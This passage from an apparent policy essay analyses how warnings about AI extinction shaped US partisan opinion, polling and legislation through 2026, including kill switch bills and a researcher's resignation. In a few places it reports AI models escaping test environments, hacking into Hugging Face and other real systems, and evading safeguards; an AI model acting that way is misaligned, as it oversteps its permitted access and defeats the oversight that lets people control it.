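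Conservatives did not become less worried than they were in 2023, as they should have if publicity about extinction had provoked a backlash on the right. But their level of worry could also have stayed flat because two influences offset each other. Conservatives may have become more worried after hearing the same warnings as liberals, then less worried after hearing President Trump argue against slowing AI development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Trump objected because China could gain an advantage. No poll can distinguish these offsetting influences from simple indifference.

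Merkley and Stecula's explanation for climate may also apply to AI, with the parties reversed. Liberals could be more worried about AI partly because a president they distrust is promoting it. Their concern could then fall if a Democratic president embraced the industry. An author who wrote about AI in 2025 would also be less responsible for the rise in concern among liberals and for the party division.

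### Why other polls find agreement

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters and called the differences between the parties negligible. A September survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), found both agreement and division.

| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
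|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory standards are better than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | More concerned than excited about AI | 61% | 52% | 9 |
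| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The kind of question explains much of the difference. The parties agree most about goals and basic safeguards, and less about how alarming the situation is. The pattern also appears within single surveys, where the sponsor and the respondents are the same. AP-NORC found a 22-point party gap on the speed of AI development, but similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, as did about eight in ten adults overall. The parties also agreed about protecting workers, but minimizing environmental harm mattered more to Democrats and competing with China mattered more to Republicans.

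Respondents also give up nothing by supporting an off switch. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the alternative was allowing local data centers with no AI rules, 57 percent chose to ban them, but only 38 percent did when the alternative was allowing them with guardrails. In the question on mandatory standards, the "no regulation" option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, so part of the 78 percent support for standards may reflect dislike of that arrangement. A majority supported federal oversight under all eight wordings, but the share ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording.

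The AI Policy Institute designed, ran and published its own survey, and its report reads as a case for regulation. According to one chart heading, every oversight measure tested got more than 65 percent support among Republicans, but the same report puts Republican support at 61 percent for government-led safety standards and 49 percent for coordination with allies. The institute recruited respondents from online panels that anyone can join, while AP-NORC drew its sample at random from the population.

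Even so, the sponsor probably did not create the agreement, since AP-NORC, which has no obvious stake in regulation, found it too. The institute's sample does not look very unusual either, since 56 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, close to the 52 percent in a Pew survey reported in August (TechSpot, *Pew survey*). Its results for smaller groups are less certain. It found that concern rises with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and older, but AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

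Quinnipiac, a university with its own polling institute, found in late September that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. So high a figure limits how far the parties can disagree. Suppose that Republicans made up 30 percent of the sample and that all 14 percent who did not express support were Republicans. Then

(30 − 14) ÷ 30 ≈ 53 percent

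of Republicans would still have supported the standards. A majority of both parties is therefore almost certain. But in this extreme case every Democrat would be in favor, and the gap would be 47 points. A majority in both parties can coexist with severe polarization.

Voters have not yet decided which party to trust on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Party leaders can therefore still shape their supporters' views, especially once a bill requires a choice between safety and speed.

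The Quinnipiac University Poll also measured the credibility of some of the best-known people who have warned about AI. Only 24 percent of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74 percent had little or none. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival, the two groups must overlap by at least

73 + 74 − 100 = 47 percent

Close to half of Americans distrust the heads of AI companies and still worry about the danger that several of them have described. The public can evidently accept a warning without coming to trust everyone who gives it. The poll does not show whether the warnings reduced trust, because people have many other reasons to distrust these companies.

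### Concern without priority

Fear of extinction has had little effect on what voters consider most important. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, which ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In the survey, 27 percent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Exactly 25 percent held the first view without giving AI that priority, which leaves

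27 − 25 = 2 percent

who did both. So about two-thirds of the voters who gave AI priority did not think it likely to cause extinction. They must have had other reasons, as agenda-setting theory would suggest, given how little AI news concerned extinction.

"Don't care" is too strong for the 25 percent, because each voter could name only two issues, and someone who fears AI may still have a more urgent problem, such as rent. The 27 percent may also include people who expect extinction in a distant century.

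Gallup asks people to name the most important problem without giving them a list of issues, so AI is less likely to come up than in a poll that lists it. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 28 percent named the government or poor leadership, 12 percent immigration and 11 percent the high cost of living. Fewer than 1 percent named the advance of computers and technology, the category closest to AI, and the same was true in five of the previous six months. This may understate the salience of AI, since Gallup could count people who fear losing a job to AI under unemployment. But only 1 percent named unemployment in July, so the technology figure can be missing few people for that reason.

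Decades of coverage have produced widespread worry about climate change, but very few Americans call it the country's most important problem. In March, 44 percent told Gallup that they worried a great deal about global warming, close to the highest level since 1989. In July, 1 percent named the environment, a category that included climate change and pollution, as the most important problem.

Jain and the political analyst Kobe Yank-Jacobs expect AI to stay a low priority until voters see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters in The Argument's survey opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how much voters would punish Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will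 make AI a priority. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 percent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but voters who expect this will not necessarily base their own votes on it.

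## What lawmakers and governments did after the AI warnings

Lawmakers sometimes take up a danger that few voters consider a priority, and since 2023 many have taken up the risk of losing control over AI. Their responses differ greatly in effort and legal force. A post on X takes a minute, while a hearing takes staff time and puts statements on the record. Sponsors can use a bill to show what they want, but most bills die in committee. Only a statute or a binding order can make a company act against its wishes.

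### Letters, pledges and a summit in 2023

No government imposed the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in March 2023. In May, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models. Congress did not create one, and the White House sought voluntary pledges from companies instead. In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to test models before release, guard against insider threats and share information about risks. Eight more joined in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

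President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on the day he returned to office.

Britain had announced in June that it would host a summit on AI safety, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." The declaration did not oblige them to do anything. The summit's more lasting results were the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States each founded and the international report that governments commissioned, which Bengio leads. In 2025 both countries dropped "safety" from their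 institutes' names but kept them open, which broadly fits Downs's argument that institutions created while an issue has public attention tend to outlast that attention.

The British announcement came eight days after the statement on extinction, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak could have reached the same decision without any public letter. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement appeared, and ChatGPT had already made AI a major subject for governments.

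### Washington cools and California legislates

In 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed a federal agency or coordinating body to enforce safeguards on only the largest models, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). The proposal did not become law. By then IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were telling Congress that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, said after months of talks with IBM and its allies that his colleagues had become more realistic. He said AI could do serious harm, but not through "an army of evil robots."

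The change of president reinforced this. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which was a clear signal to Republicans from one of their party's leaders. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that the White House's desire to see the leading companies succeed largely overshadowed talk of regulating them.

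Some members of Congress moved the other way. In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. Despite that subtitle, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now," according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said he was working on a safety bill. The witnesses included Mark Beall, who heads an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, and the Republicans present included Nathaniel Moran of Texas. A year later, both men were connected with a bill on shutting down AI systems.

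States acted on AI risk when Congress did not. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 |
| Safety plan | Required, with yearly outside audits | Large developers must publish one |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
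| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 1047 had famous supporters, including Musk, Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Public warnings helped the bill pass the legislature, but Newsom did not sign it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on their report. Newsom signed that bill, which was milder than SB 1047.

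The federal government then tried to override the states. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, sought a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 he asked Congress to override the state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026).

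### Direct contact with lawmakers

Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a hearing, recommended it and remarked that the title tells it all. This was the clearest sign that the book had reached Congress. He later cited it in a UCLA commencement speech, published by his office, in which he described his bill to fund research on a "small box" that would monitor a larger AI system and prevent it from developing ambition or a survival instinct.

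Sherman had already warned the House about machines more intelligent than people in 2007, when Yudkowsky and Soares were almost unknown in Washington. The book gave him a bestseller to cite. In June 2026 he also offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a nonbinding "sense of Congress" statement that the government should work with AI companies on research into controlling such tendencies.

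ControlAI's staff ask lawmakers for private meetings, explain the risk of extinction and then ask them to sign a public statement. The most detailed assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a coauthor. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. They report that 125 British lawmakers signed in the 16 months to May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About half of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

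The assessment compares ControlAI with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of 246 members of the two houses at Westminster in about five and a half years. Of ControlAI's signers, 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the fairer comparison uses the other 93:

93 ÷ 16 ≈ 5.8 a month for ControlAI

246 ÷ 66 ≈ 3.7 a month for Zero Hour

ControlAI is still ahead, though by less than the headline total suggests, and a new campaign can start with the lawmakers who are easiest to persuade. The Big Ask, a campaign for a British climate law, won signatures from 412 members of the House of Commons, or 64 percent, before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI had signatures from about 46 members, or 7 percent.

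A rough comparison using ControlAI's figures also suggests that private briefings won signatures at a much higher rate than public pressure. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced about one signature for every two meetings with an undecided lawmaker. Lawmakers who accept a meeting may already be sympathetic, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

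Signatures have led to two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and one proposed rule. In March 2026, a cross-party group in the Commons proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it by May. British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

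In Canada, ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 members of Parliament and senators, over a quarter of Parliament, in just over nine months. More than 30 backed its call for an international ban on superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists one signer, Martin Champoux, as signing for all the members of the Bloc Québécois, so one party may account for much of the total. Parliamentary committees also heard from the campaign's allies. In a House of Commons transcript, one witness advises Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil. These efforts had not produced a Canadian ban.

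### From doubt to a kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, changed his position twice. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and signed the statement on extinction. According to lgonza, he was still the only sitting legislator in the world to have signed such a statement when ControlAI began its campaign in December 2024. But earlier in 2024, while cochairing the House task force, he told Politico that fear of the most advanced models was not enough reason to legislate. He first wanted to know exactly which harm a law was meant to prevent.

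In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office cites both incidents and states that the danger "is no longer theoretical."

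A bipartisan bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain a kill switch, meaning the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use it in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The bill would do less about the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which an AI copies itself onto outside computers, because the developer might not be able to shut down the copies.

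Lieu had probably drafted the *AI Kill Switch Act* before OpenAI's disclosure. The bill's text has a drafting stamp of July 13, ten days before its introduction, and *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), republished by Lieu's office, puts the disclosure only "days" before the introduction. The June shutdown better explains the bill's origin. In an op-ed, Lieu complained that Washington had to improvise with a trade law that offered nothing between inaction and a complete shutdown. The escape helped him argue that the bill was urgent. Beall's AI Policy Network, ControlAI and several other groups endorsed the bill the day it was introduced, so advocates were also ready.

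### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He added that senior people expressed fear in private but softened their language for the press.

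Several people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems follow human intentions, said Coxon was right and put the chance of extinction within the next ten years above 10 percent. Coxon had written about the end of this decade, less than four years away, but news stories often merged the two timeframes.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said that he left two months before his shares would have vested, which counts against the suspicion that he was promoting the company. He kept his equity in OpenAI. The interview was less alarming than his post. In it, he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

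More experienced researchers had said much the same thing but reached far fewer people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared the posts.

| Who resigned | When | Views of the post | Public opposition to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Barely existed |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Just becoming a majority |
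| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days | 71 percent or more against a local one |

Coxon's post had about 16 times as many views as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's. It reached 142 million views within about 36 hours, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. The Associated Press wrote that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

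Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that AI-related stocks fell worldwide the following Monday, after leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development.

### Who responded and who did not believe it

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress who called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, and a handful were Republicans. According to Rozen, the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who rarely took part in debates on AI.

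| Lawmaker | Party | Response that week |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Chris Murphy | Democrat | Said companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first" |
| Sen. Mark Kelly | Democrat | Said Washington needed to wake up |
| Rep. Anna Paulina Luna | Republican | Asked for a special session of Congress on AI |
| Sen. Ruben Gallego | Democrat | Proposed a bipartisan select committee |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal | Democrat | Wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards |
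| Sen. Josh Hawley | Republican | Sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack |
| Rep. Ted Lieu | Democrat | Promoted the kill switch bill he had introduced in July |
| Sen. Ted Cruz | Republican | Called the risks frightening and pointed to a bill already in negotiation |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | Independent | Promised a bill to ban superintelligence |

Much of the response was talk, though Hawley and Blumenthal went further and demanded information. Both asked about the incidents rather than Coxon's forecast. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, said Congress could not ignore the realities of AI, but he also said "we need AI to flourish."

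Other Republicans doubted the warnings or the companies' motives. Trump largely dismissed the warnings as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). Two weeks after calling the risks frightening, Cruz told Raw Story that much of what he had heard looked like "rent-seeking" by giant companies that wanted the government to protect them from competition (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). Senator Rick Scott of Florida was also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation, but he said people with families should not be building something that would kill them. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products, though he wanted their engineers to focus on safety.

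Coxon's doubters also included the top Democrat on a House committee, who told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is direct evidence, though from only one unnamed lawmaker, that an extreme warning can reduce trust in the person who gives it among members of Congress. The lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI because it could study the subject. Coxon could therefore help put AI on the agenda even of someone who did not believe him.

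### Why September 2026?

A post with more than 100 million views and a burst of statements from Congress came in the same week. Coxon's resignation can explain new urgency about lawmakers' AI proposals, but they were already under way. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that the resignation largely motivated a bipartisan Senate bill by Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune. But Thune told Reuters in July that he had been working on the bill for some time. Lieu's bill also dated from July, and Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence.

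The escapes from test environments better explain much of the legislative activity. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and both paused some of their tests. Lawmakers sent OpenAI requests for information weeks before Coxon resigned. In August, Lieu said that continuing hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass his bill that year, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). An escape is an event that investigators can examine, unlike a forecast of extinction. Still, the incidents had been public for more than a month before dozens of lawmakers spoke up in three days, so the post probably determined the timing.

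Lichtenberg reports that local opposition to data centers blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Opponents worried mainly about electricity bills and their neighborhoods, which explains why the House leadership scheduled a vote on data centers, rather than on loss of control, for the week after Coxon's post. But people who already disliked the industry may have been quicker to share an accusation against it. Sharma's post came just as opinion on data centers was turning, and few people saw it.

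In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, had already signed a letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules. "The AI policy window is open, for now," he wrote (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). These statements made Coxon's claim harder to dismiss as the view of one recent hire, but they also gave Republicans a reason to suspect a scheme by large companies.

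Lobbyists had already made AI a familiar subject on Capitol Hill. Public Citizen found that 1,332 federal lobbyists, or 11 percent of the total, worked on AI in 2022, rising to 3,570, or 26 percent, by 2025. Many represented companies that opposed strict rules, so the count measures lobbying activity rather than pressure for safety. In Kingdon's terms, though, the proposals that lawmakers turned to in September came out of years of meetings.

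No one can cleanly separate these causes, because Coxon differed from Leike and Sharma in several ways at once. He wrote after the escapes, during the data center backlash, and with senior colleagues publicly backing him. Chance may also have played a part, since early shares can make one post spread widely while an equally good one does not. The incidents and the earlier lobbying probably account for most of the bills, and the post probably accounts for the sudden increase in the number of lawmakers talking about them. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts together demanded a strong response (ARI, 2026).

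### Two bills and no vote

The bill by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune had the best chance of passing. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would have required companies to take reasonable precautions against harm and allowed the government to block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats," a narrower range of risks than Coxon had warned about.

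On September 10, Gold reported that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, they were again disagreeing over how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). ARI and its allies wanted binding government standards and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. By September 16, the window for action before the election was "essentially shut," according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that there would be no committee action before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

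Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further with their bill of September 23, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could in some cases get up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the ban would extend to systems with "precursor characteristics," such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Some existing systems might already meet that definition.

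Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had backed Lieu's bill, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach." The bill had almost no chance in a Republican Congress. The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win.

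### The election and the calls for agreements

In November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. According to the analysis, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, was reportedly open to a select committee with subpoena power, according to LaCasse.

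On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company can also reverse a voluntary delay at any time.

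The same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the British government's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain would pursue the compact as G20 president in 2027. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. Both were proposals for negotiations and imposed no duties on companies.

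### What has become law

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on human extinction or loss of control of AI. In 2025 it had addressed a more immediate harm with the Take It Down Act, which required websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI. In April 2026, Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* described lawmakers as increasingly focused on the risks of chatbots to children. The binding rules on the most advanced models came from Europe and U.S. states.

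| Law | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety plans and report critical incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect in 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
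| California SB 813 | Signed in 2026 | State must designate independent bodies to assess new frontier models, with a deadline of January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | State must set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029 |

In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let the federal government examine their most advanced models before release. The order set a review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). That same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models under export rules written for other purposes. Officials could stop a model without a new law, but only with rules that even supporters of regulation considered a crude tool.

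Legislatures had passed all five laws in the table before Coxon resigned. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and negotiators later added the duties for the most capable models, as warnings about those models spread. The United States adopted no comparable rule in the three months after the most widely seen warning about AI. That is a short time for any legislature. California's had ended its 2026 session in August, and the Congress elected in November had not yet met.
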